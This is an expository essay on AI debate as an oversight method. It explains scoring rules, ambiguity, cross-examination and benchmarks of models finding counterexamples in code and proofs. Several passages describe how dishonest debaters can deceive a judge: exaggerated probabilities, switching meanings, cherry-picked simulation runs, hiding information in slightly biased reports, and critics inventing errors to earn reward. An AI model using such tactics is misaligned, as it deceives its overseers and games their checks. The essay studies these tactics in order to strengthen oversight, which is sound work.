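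Chosen evidence can be better than random evidence. In the digit experiment, the judge did better with pixels the two debaters chose than with random ones, because a few well-placed pixels can distinguish one digit from another. Chosen examples don't help the judge assess a percentage in the same way, because a percentage depends on how common each kind of case is.

The judge also has to know which population to sample. The program that drops repeated items would almost certainly pass a million tests on random lists of ten 32-bit integers, because only about one such list in a hundred million contains a repeat. But it would often fail on lists of people's ages, where repeats are common. "It works on 99% of lists" becomes a definite claim only once the debaters agree on which lists they mean and how often each kind comes up.

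### When an improbable result counts as a refutation

Ten failures in 300 tests would be improbable if at most 1% of lists fail, but they don't strictly contradict that claim. Popper recognised that this was a serious problem for his theory, because physicists successfully use probability statements that no observation can contradict. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, and over enough tosses it almost certainly will, although everyone who saw such a run would stop believing that the coin was fair. Even if long runs of heads kept recurring, someone could still call them all one unusual stretch of an even longer sequence.

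Without some restriction, people could use probability to explain away anything. Popper imagines someone who holds that particles move at random and that the law of gravity is an accident. If the world lasts long enough, all the particles will almost certainly move as if the law were true for some period, and perhaps we live in that period. No observation refutes this story, and a similar one would fit any other regularity.

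Popper's solution is a methodological rule that scientists should neglect extreme improbabilities and never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. He accepts that all the molecules in a small volume of gas might briefly gather in one part of it. But a physicist who saw this could not reproduce it, and so could not rule out a mistake in the observation. If a physicist can reproduce a deviation from the predicted frequency, they should treat the probability estimate as false.

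The rule doesn't fix how improbable "extreme" is, and Popper argues that with enough observations this hardly matters. Coin tosses illustrate his point. The table shows how far the share of heads can be from 50% before the judge rejects the claim that the coin is fair:

| Tosses | If the judge neglects chances below 1 in 1,000 | If the judge neglects chances below 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
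| 1,000,000 | 0.16 percentage points | 0.31 percentage points |

With a million tosses, a judge who is a million times more cautious allows only 0.15 percentage points more deviation. How cautious to be matters much more with a hundred tosses, and debaters could reasonably disagree about it.

A judge can apply the rule by drawing a second sample. If the program fails on 1% of lists and the first ten failures were bad luck, another 300 tests will probably find about three failures. If new samples keep finding about ten, the judge should reject the 1% figure. Resampling doesn't work for an event that happens only once. If Alice says a bridge has a 98% chance of surviving the winter, and it collapses, nobody can repeat that winter to find out whether she was wrong or unlucky.

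### 98% against 99.99%

Training can still reward honest probabilities for events that happen only once, because the debaters answer many different questions. But if the better answer to each question wins, training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. *Debate update* describes a claim whose honest probability is 98%, where the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's number is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time.

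Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score for stating the probability it actually believes. One such rule scores a debater by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the example, the scores are:

| Outcome | How often | Honest debater (98%) | Dishonest debater (99.99%) | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
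| The claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.020 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | +5.298 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 | +0.086 |

The honest debater falls slightly behind on most questions but gains far more on the few where the claim is false. If the true probability is $p$ and the opponent says $q$, the honest debater's average lead is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

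This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so exaggeration lowers a debater's average score. This deters exaggeration only if debaters aim for the highest average score, because the dishonest debater still scores higher on 98% of the questions.

Some proper scoring rules penalise exaggeration less strongly. One common rule penalises a debater by the square of the gap between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. Honesty is still best under this rule, but the honest debater's average lead is only $(0.9999-0.98)^2$, or about 0.0004, on a scale from 0 to 1. A training process could easily miss a difference that small.

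Someone also has to supply the outcome. If the judge's opinion is used instead, the rule rewards the debater who best predicts that opinion, even if it is wrong.

Scoring each probability separately can also mislead the judge when the answers depend on one another. Suppose the dishonest debater's argument requires both A and B to be true, and the honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which. If the honest debater gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will put the chance that both are true at 25%. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters take earlier answers into account when giving each new one. The honest debater says that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance if A is true, so the chance that both are true is zero.

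Irving and colleagues had already noticed that rewarding debaters only for winning encourages them to gamble. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight that lowers their expected final score but gives them some chance of winning. A losing debater might do the same with a subtle argument or a lie. The researchers suggest that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of that score, so that debaters no longer benefit from gambles that lower their average score. They also suggest making debaters state their confidence in each piece of evidence. A debater could then offer a weak point honestly, and the opponent could attack it only if the stated confidence was too high. The researchers wanted experiments before relying on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

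### When every step is plausible

Repeatedly halving a long computation can expose a false step if each step has only one correct result. In a simulation with random steps, such as a weather forecast with random gusts of wind, each step has many possible results. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest Alice could choose the random results herself, making each step plausible but the outcome extremely unlikely.

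Suppose the simulation is a thousand coin tosses and Alice reports that all of them landed heads. Heads is a plausible result for any particular toss, so Bob objects to the total instead, because a thousand tosses usually give between about 484 and 516 heads. Irving and colleagues hope that an honest debater can sometimes expose a misleading simulation by finding a measurement showing that the random fluctuations don't cancel out as they should. They doubt that such a measurement always exists.

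Bob can't refute Alice just by showing that her sequence is improbable, because every sequence of a thousand tosses has the same probability, $2^{-1000}$. He needs a feature that is rare among typical runs and that he can describe to the judge, but a carefully chosen run may not have one. For example, Alice could simulate a storm a thousand times and present the only run in which it hits a certain city. The winds and pressures in that run might all look normal, because the run is genuine and only her selection of it is misleading.

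One way to stop her is to fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, so that each step has one correct result again. The halving game then works in theory. But Irving and colleagues think real AI systems probably couldn't learn to play it, especially if the simulation is chaotic, meaning that tiny early changes lead to very different outcomes.

Bob could instead present another plausible run that leads to a different conclusion, such as one in which the storm misses the city. This is evidence that a single run isn't enough to decide whether to evacuate. But a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a typical run, because he can often find an unusual but plausible alternative. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural protocol for random simulations.

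Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed doubly-efficient debate to cover AI systems that behave randomly. Alice has to commit to a probability for an uncertain step, as in their caffeine example, and the judge can check that probability against a sample.

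## When a counterexample fails to settle the matter

When the sorting program returns 1, 2 for Bob's list 2, 2, 1, Alice can still defend her claim that it sorts every list correctly. She can reply that the screen hides repeated numbers, that lists with repeats were never valid inputs, or that by "sorts" she only meant putting items in order. Any of these replies could be true, so the judge can't simply refuse to hear them.

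### Blaming another assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To predict what an instrument will show, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instrument and its surroundings. If the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is false, but logic doesn't identify which. Let $T$ be the claim under test, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ the other assumptions and $O$ the predicted observation. If

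$$T\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n\;\vdash\;O,\qquad\text{then}\qquad\neg O\;\vdash\;\neg T\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_n.$$

The American philosopher W. V. Quine took this further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

In the sorting dispute, the judge has to assume that Bob's list reached the program as he typed it, that the computer ran the program properly and that the screen shows the whole output. The judge can test these assumptions by having a second program count the returned items, or by repeating the run on another machine. Alice could then blame the second program too, and no number of checks rules out every such reply. But her explanation would need several unrelated faults that all happen to look like one bug, which soon becomes less plausible than a real bug in the sorting program.

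"Something else went wrong" is an existential claim, so Alice should have to name the faulty assumption, which Bob can then test. Otherwise Bob has to defend every assumption behind the test, and there is no obvious limit to how many there are.

When an observation contradicts a theory, it is sometimes right to blame another assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the oddity without it. Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because astronomers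 could work out from each one where to look.

Irving and colleagues describe a game for people in which a rescue of this kind fails. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge a single pixel. Alice says truthfully that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is defending "dog", says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob's explanation therefore leads to a new prediction that one pixel can refute. The researchers played the game only informally, but they found lying extremely difficult once the players knew what they were doing.

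### "That input was never valid"

If Alice says that lists with repeats don't count, she replaces $\forall x\,P(x)$ with

$$\forall x\,(V(x)\to P(x)),$$

where $P(x)$ means that the program sorts $x$ correctly and $V(x)$ means that $x$ is valid. If "valid" means "without repeats", she has made a smaller claim that Bob can still test. If she calls a list valid only when the program sorts it correctly, her claim becomes $\forall x\,(P(x)\to P(x))$, which is true of every program, including one that never works.

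Popper used the term *ad hoc* for changes that serve only to save a theory. He would accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the theory more testable. "The screen hides repeated numbers" meets this standard because it predicts that other programs will also seem to lose repeated numbers on the same screen. "Lists with repeats don't count" fails because it makes the claim rule out less. Popper allowed people to change their definitions as long as they treated the result as a new theory and tested it afresh.

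The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the same habit in mathematics. In *Proofs and Refutations*, first published in 1963–64, he imagines a class discussing Euler's formula $V-E+F=2$ for solids with flat faces, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ count the corners, edges and faces. A cube gives $8-12+6=2$. One pupil offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives $16-24+12=4$. Another pupil protests that this is a monster, not a real polyhedron, and proposes a definition that excludes it. The next counterexample is a pair of tetrahedra joined along one edge, which gives $6-11+8=3$, so the definition has to change again.

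Lakatos called this tactic monster-barring. He preferred to find the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and make that step's unstated assumption a condition of the theorem. Alice could do the same by finding the line of code that discards an item equal to its neighbour. She would then have a reason, other than avoiding Bob's example, to claim that the program sorts every list that has no repeated items.

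Sometimes an input was never valid. Java's standard sorting method lets programmers supply their own comparison rule, and its documentation forbids rules that rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A programmer who breaks this condition and gets a strange result hasn't found a bug. The judge can tell this case from monster-barring by checking whether the condition existed before the counterexample. An agreed specification also helps. The KeY project's specification for a Java sorting routine requires the output to be a permutation of the input, which would have ruled out Alice's claim that "sorts" only meant "puts in order".

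A strict judge could make Alice lose as soon as she narrows her claim, just as she loses for switching from Alaska to Hawaii. But this would also punish an honest debater whose answer was right in substance but worded slightly too broadly. Barnes and colleagues' rules are more forgiving, since they let a debater concede an objection and add it to the argument. One reader of their post anticipated that a debater who is losing on a point could instead argue that it is irrelevant. How well that works depends on how much the judge rewards debaters for being right about small points.

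### Claims that allow exceptions

People still say that birds fly even though they know that penguins don't. Linguists call sentences like "birds fly" generics. This sentence is weaker than "all birds fly", but generics don't simply mean "most" either. Most people accept that ducks lay eggs and reject the claim that ducks are female, although only female ducks lay eggs, so the number of ducks that fit each claim can't explain why people accept one and reject the other.

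In 1980 Raymond Reiter published a logic for reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly." If Tweety is a bird, and nothing else we know implies that Tweety can't fly, we may conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we withdraw that conclusion but keep the rule for other birds, so a counterexample defeats one application of the rule without refuting the rule itself.

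"The program sorts lists correctly" can also be a generic claim, which allows exceptions, so Alice can dismiss 2, 2, 1 as one. Before giving an example, Bob should ask her to state either a universal claim with its exceptions listed or a percentage for an agreed population of lists. One unlisted failure refutes the universal claim, and a random sample can test the percentage. If she says only that the program works "under normal conditions", he needs to ask what counts as normal, because her claim is empty again if "normal" means "whenever it works".

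Requiring this precision can make an honest debater lose. A doctor, for example, may know that a drug lowers blood pressure without being able to list every patient in whom it won't. If the rules make the doctor defend a universal claim, a dishonest opponent can win by citing one unusual patient.

### Two meanings of "the iceberg"

Alice's reply that "sorts" only meant "puts in order" would do little harm if she kept to that meaning, since the output 1, 2 is in order. It does harm if she defends her claim with the weak meaning and then uses the strong one to conclude that the program is safe for a hospital's records.

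Barnes and colleagues met this problem in 2019 in debates about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside. The argument sounds reasonable because "the iceberg" can mean two things:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
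|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the trapped air | No | Yes |

A floating object displaces its own weight in water. Air weighs almost nothing, so the amount of water displaced barely changes when the air escapes. More of the ice is then below the waterline, but it takes up room that the air bubble had filled.

The argument has the form "X is true, and X implies Y", where X has two possible meanings. Under the first, X is true but doesn't imply Y. Under the second, X implies Y but is false. The dishonest debater uses the first meaning when the opponent challenges X and the second when the opponent challenges the inference. A debate follows only one line of dispute, which keeps it short but also means the judge never sees both defences together.

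The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this only sometimes worked, partly because each argument was limited to 250 characters. "Displacement" was ambiguous too. It could mean the volume of ice under water, the water displaced by the ice's weight, or even displaced air. The judge also couldn't rule against every ambiguous statement, because honest debaters make them as well.

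### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that this was hopeless because a debate could go in too many directions. Chelsea Voss's suggestion led to a better method, cross-examination. After each statement, the system saves a copy of the debater who made it. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about what happened after the statement.

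In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers only the ice or the air as well. If the answer is "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference that the water must spill over. If the answer includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that all of this sinks lower, because the air escapes. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning.

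A copy might answer at random, but if it gives each of the two meanings half the time, ten copies will produce both answers in 99.8% of cases, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal. Likewise, before revealing his list, Bob could ask Alice's copy whether lists with repeats are valid, whether a sorted list may lose items and whether she accepts what the screen shows.

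In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Suppose the debaters disagree about a computation whose memory is too large to describe in the transcript. A dishonest Alice can describe its state at the halfway point so vaguely that one interpretation fits the first half and another fits the second. Bob can cross-examine her by asking copies of Alice from the start of the debate for individual bits of that state. If the copies answer consistently, they commit Alice to one exact state, and Bob can find the half that contains a false step. If Alice later gives a different value for one of those bits, Bob can quote the earlier answer.

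Barnes and colleagues say that this raises the limit of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long. The judge never has to read the whole witness, because the copies can supply any disputed part. The proof assumes that each debater can predict how the other will answer, so Barnes and colleagues want both debaters to be copies of the same model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the rule as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true. It adds that obfuscated arguments remain a problem. A copy can tell Bob what Alice meant, but it can't find an error that neither debater knows how to find.

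Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for a saved copy. A debater who gives an unexpected answer can confirm it, and both sides then replay the debate from that point. Alternatively, each debater can have a partner who leaves the room, returns to read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. They had not tested the version with partners. They found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but gave no win rates.

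The researchers also worried about how it would affect training. A dishonest debater benefits from answers that its opponent can't predict but its own copies can. Since the opponent is also a copy, they suspected the game has no stable solution. Readers of the post also objected that a debater could ask something so obscure that even honest copies would disagree, and then present the disagreement as evidence of lying.

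Holland and colleagues found a different gap in the version of doubly-efficient debate that handles uncertain steps. When the conclusion's sensitivity $K$ is 1, the judge rejects a reported probability only if it differs from a sample average by at least 1/600. A debater can convey different messages by making its reports slightly too high or slightly too low. Each report passes, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together, so that the judge can detect small errors that add up in the same direction.

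### Declaring the digit first

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues gives early evidence that commitment helps the honest side. They trained the judge on random sets of nonzero pixels from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debating programs revealed four or six pixels in total. The programs chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game with full access to the judge, so their play was close to optimal.

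When both programs had to name a digit at the start, the judge compared only those two digits. The researchers played a game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. In the version without a fixed claim, the liar won if the judge gave any wrong verdict.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, no fixed claim | Honest wins, claim fixed first |
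|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The two versions differ in the order of the quantifiers. Without a fixed claim, the honest player needs pixels that put the true digit ahead of all nine others. If the liar has to commit to a digit, such as 3, the honest player can look just for pixels that rule out a 3. This commitment helped more when there were fewer pixels, adding 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six.

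The lies that still worked best after commitment were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, especially when the 8 was really a 5 or the 9 was really a 4. An 8 has roughly the strokes of a 5 plus one more, so nearly every bright pixel in a 5 also fits an 8. Since the players could reveal only nonzero pixels, they could show a stroke that didn't fit the claimed digit but couldn't show that one was missing. Irving and colleagues call this the likely explanation but did not rerun the game with dark pixels allowed.

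*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proves that, in a simplified version of this game, the true answer wins if it depends on at most $N$ features of the world and each debater can reveal $N$ of them, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant. The theorem assumes that debaters may reveal any feature, which the digit game did not allow.

A later rerun, described in the LessWrong post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, makes the benefit of commitment look less general. It divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. One agent named a digit, and an opposing agent tried to undermine it. Unlike the 2018 judge, the judges here trained on the debates themselves. The table gives their accuracy on MNIST when each agent revealed two cells:

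| When the opposing agent names its own digit | Judge sees only the cells | Judge also sees the named digits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| Before any cells appear | 58.4% | 94.0% |
| After all the cells appear | 87.8% | 94.1% |
| No opposing agent | 95.8% | 94.4% |

The 58.4% comes from a loophole that let the opposing agent name the same digit as the first agent. When it did, neither agent had a reason to show useful cells. The 2018 experiment avoided this by requiring one player to lie. When the judge could see the named digits, the timing hardly mattered, and the judge learned mostly to believe the first agent while penalising detectable lies. With a trained judge, no form of debate clearly beat a single agent, but with an untrained judge, debate classified images correctly more often than a single agent at full strength, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six sets of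 images, only two of which showed digits.

The 2018 comparison used the same judge with and without a fixed claim, so committing to a claim did help with that judge. The rerun suggests that part of this advantage could disappear once a judge learns how debaters select their evidence.

### Tests with language models

Experiments with language models usually fix each debater's answer from the start. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) assigns the two models opposing answers and includes an interactive version in which the judge can ask either one to clarify a claim. But the debater has seen the debate so far when it replies, so it can still choose whichever meaning suits its current position.

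*LM vs LM* (2023) comes closer to cross-examination. One model questions another over several turns about a factual claim the second model has made, looking for inconsistent answers. This substantially improved the detection of factual errors, which suggests that a language model's false claims often conflict with its other answers. However, the models were making ordinary mistakes, not trying to defeat an opponent, and a debater trained to win could learn to keep a false story consistent.

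Neither experiment involved questioning an earlier copy of a debater. This would be easy with language models, because cutting the transcript back to the disputed statement recreates the debater as it was when it wrote that statement.

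## How often AI models find counterexamples

Debate needs debaters who can find a real counterexample when an opponent's claim is false, and some protection against debaters who allege one when the claim is true. Researchers usually measure the two behaviors separately. The detection rate is the share of false claims in which a model finds an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims in which it alleges one.

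Either rate is easy to make perfect by itself. A model that calls every proof wrong misses no wrong proof, and a model that calls every proof right raises no false alarms. Suppose a judge thinks a proof equally likely to be valid or invalid, and a model with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ then objects to it. The probability that the proof is invalid becomes

$$\frac{d}{d+f}.$$

If both rates are 70%, the probability stays at 50%, and the judge has learned nothing from the objection.

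False alarms do less harm when the judge can check the alleged error, which makes code the simplest place to start.

### Breaking wrong programs

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from Codeforces programming contests. Each of its 324 items pairs a problem with a contestant's program that gives a wrong answer on some input. The model has to write a script that prints such an input. A validator checks that the input is within the problem's limits, and then both the wrong program and a correct one run on it. If the outputs differ, the model has found a counterexample.

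The researchers wanted bugs that were hard to find, so they preferred programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and they threw out 58 programs that random inputs broke within a minute. They also removed 21 programs with a deliberately planted bug that appears only when the input contains one particular, unlikely number. Contestants earn points for breaking each other's programs, so these bugs may have been bait. A dishonest debater could plant the same kind of bug, although the ones in these programs were easy to spot by reading the code.

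The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for at most 9.3% of the incorrect programs in any set-up, even when it could see a correct solution. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that it could solve about 49% of the same problems. They conclude that refuting a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than writing a correct one. Part of the gap arises because they picked bugs that were hard to find, while the problems only had to exceed a modest level of difficulty.

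REFUTE contains no correct programs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. It does show how an honest mistake can produce a false counterexample. In one set-up, the models wrote their own simple solution and searched at random for inputs where its output differed from that of the contestant's program. On average, 35% of the searches ended with a false counterexample, usually because the model's solution was wrong.

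Newer models with better tools score much higher on a related task. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave models a place to run code, several ways of generating inputs and up to five rounds of revision. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the wrong programs and GPT-5-mini broke 51.4%. DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.8% with its reasoning mode off.

These figures replace REFUTE's as a guide to what models can do, but the difference between 9% and 65% doesn't measure progress. The later experiment used faulty programs that a weak set of tests had missed, and a model also got credit for making a program crash, run too slowly or use too much memory. Revision explains only a little of the difference, since GPT-5-mini still broke 46.6% of the programs without it.

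Shi and colleagues also approximated both rates by adding the successful inputs to an existing collection of tests and running the enlarged collection on right and wrong programs. On problems with a standard expected output, the enlarged collection rejected 96.3% of the wrong programs, up from 85.7%, and 4.1% of those labelled correct, up from 4.0%. They attribute the small rise among programs labelled correct to bugs the labels had missed.

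On another thousand problems, removing invalid inputs from the old tests lowered the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few of those programs had failed only on inputs that the problem didn't allow.

### Conjectures that turned out to be false

Every program in REFUTE has a bug, but nobody knows in advance whether an open conjecture in mathematics has a counterexample. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists some recent successes. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said was found using Claude Fable 5. But the paper also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence, "Successes are announced and failures are not," and nobody can calculate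 a success rate without counting the failures.

One benchmark uses a set of 68 open conjectures, fixed in advance, that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of \$300 and 72 hours. The checker rejects any proof that changes a definition on which the conjecture depends. Allowing either a proof or a disproof matters because two earlier benchmarks accepted only an object, such as a graph with certain properties, so a model couldn't score if no such object existed.

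A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture and proved another. Four other models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra disproved one more and proved two more. It also made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures. All the attempts together cost more than \$220,000.

Even this careful count doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 63 unsettled conjectures are false. It also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, because it includes only proofs that the checker accepted.

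No single example would have refuted either of the two conjectures that Astra disproved. The older one, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $N$ in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős asked whether $N$ must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$:

$$\exists c>0\;\forall A\;\bigl(N\ge c\,2^n\bigr),$$

where $A$ ranges over such sets. Any one set is compatible with a small enough $c$, and the best earlier construction ruled out only values above about 0.22. Astra's proof shows that for every $c$, however small, some set breaks the limit. This is a refutation made of replies, like the one that answers every proposed number of steps with a longer list. Astra's proof guarantees that a reply exists but doesn't say how large the set has to be.

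The second conjecture has the same logical form as "every metal has an acid that dissolves it". It concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, and colourings in which joined points have different colours. According to the conjecture, for every allowance $f(n)$ that grows without limit, however slowly, some graph needs infinitely many colours even though any $n$ of its points can be coloured with two after deleting at most $f(n)$ lines. Astra disproved this by showing that, for some allowance, every graph that meets the deletion condition needs at most three colours. That allowance is a counterexample, as a metal that no acid dissolves would be, and Lean could check the proof that no graph works for it.

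The amount of search varied even for the same model. Astra disproved the conjecture about graphs in all six attempts, which cost between \$47 and \$271 each. It disproved the conjecture about sums in two of four attempts, and those two cost \$405 and \$1,384.

Formalizing a claim also requires deciding what it means. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier agent that attempted an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set. The agent disproved the claim under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and the problem remains open under a third.

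### Errors in written proofs

Mathematicians and language models write most of their proofs in ordinary language, where no program can confirm an alleged error. Researchers instead compare a model's criticism with expert labels, which take a lot of work to produce. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labeling the steps in one collection of proofs took people more than 500 hours.

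The most useful measurements come from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, because they give both rates and also test whether the critic found the right error. Experts examined 888 model-written proofs of university-level and doctoral-level problems. Eleven models then judged each proof and explained their verdicts, and another model compared the explanations with the experts' notes. The last column here applies the formula above:

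| Model | Valid proofs it rejects | Invalid proofs it rejects | Invalid proofs it rejects for the right reason | Chance that a proof it rejects is invalid, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 91% |
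| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 89% |

A judge would have better grounds for believing an objection from Claude Opus 4.8 than one from GPT-5.5. But Claude Opus 4.8 let 62% of the invalid proofs through. Ranking the models by the first column would give nearly the opposite order to ranking them by the second.

Requiring the right reason lowered the detection rate by 12.3 percentage points on average across the eleven models. In a debate, a debater who correctly says that a proof is wrong but attacks a sound step would often lose, because the opponent can easily defend that step.

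The rates probably understate how well these models would do on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an automatic checker gave different verdicts on different attempts. The first mistake in a proof is often trivial, so their experts also distinguished fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips of notation. The models were worse at this. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a conventional omission. A debater under pressure to find something wrong has an incentive to be too strict as well.

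Models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on 31 hard problems. They also tended to reject more valid proofs, so skill at proving barely predicted the combined score for judging valid and invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rarely left its own proofs incomplete, but it often failed to detect when another model's proof was incomplete.

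Checking a proof several times helps if one objection is enough to reject it. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding a real error. At least one of eight independent checks will find it with probability

$$1-0.7^8\approx 0.94,$$

whereas a majority of them will find it only about 6% of the time. The same arithmetic multiplies mistakes. If each check has a 3% chance of objecting to a valid proof, eight checks will reject that proof about 22% of the time.

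*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this rule. A model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and the proof fails if any check finds an error. Because the model checks both halves, it doesn't need to identify which one contains the mistake, as Bob does in the halving game. On 1,000 competition solutions, this method raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate from about 66% to 82% and its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

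Huang and colleagues then read some of the supposed false alarms, all of them objections to proofs that human graders had given full marks:

| Model | Objections reviewed | Serious error found | Minor error found | Groundless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the stronger models' alarms pointed to real errors that the graders had missed. The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues were reviewing their own method. Still, the result makes it hard to trust any published false-alarm rate, because a strong critic's correct objection is counted as a false alarm when the label is wrong.

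Stricter checking had a similar drawback in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a 2026 experiment with 21 proofs. When a model judged each proof as a whole, it caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. When it had to trace every step and every outside fact, it caught all 10 but failed to confirm 3 of the valid ones. The two invalid proofs it had missed at first were orderly arguments containing false mathematical claims unfamiliar to the model, and a dishonest debater might well hide false claims in the same way.

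### Critics that can be refuted

Before models could handle proofs like these, OpenAI studied how useful AI critics were. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues tested a critic on code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

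Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second model to catch the inventions. Their critic reads a proof, describes any errors and gives a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts have already given the proof a score $s$. At first, training rewarded the critic only for following the required format and for coming close to the experts' score:

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward penalizes a critic for failing a valid proof, but not for inventing an error in an invalid one. If the experts gave a proof 0 because step 9 fails, a critic that gives it 0 for an imaginary error in step 3 still receives the full reward.

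To close the gap, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the critic's analyses and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict the ratings. It checks whether each alleged error exists and whether the errors justify the score. Its rating multiplies the critic's reward, so an invented error can now reduce the reward to zero:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores remained as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the critic for passing the same kind of check, so part of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

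"There is an error in this proof" is an existential claim, so the critic must point to an error, and the meta-verifier only has to check the errors that the critic names. Shao and colleagues found that checking named errors is easier than searching a proof from scratch, and they say that models need fewer examples to learn it.

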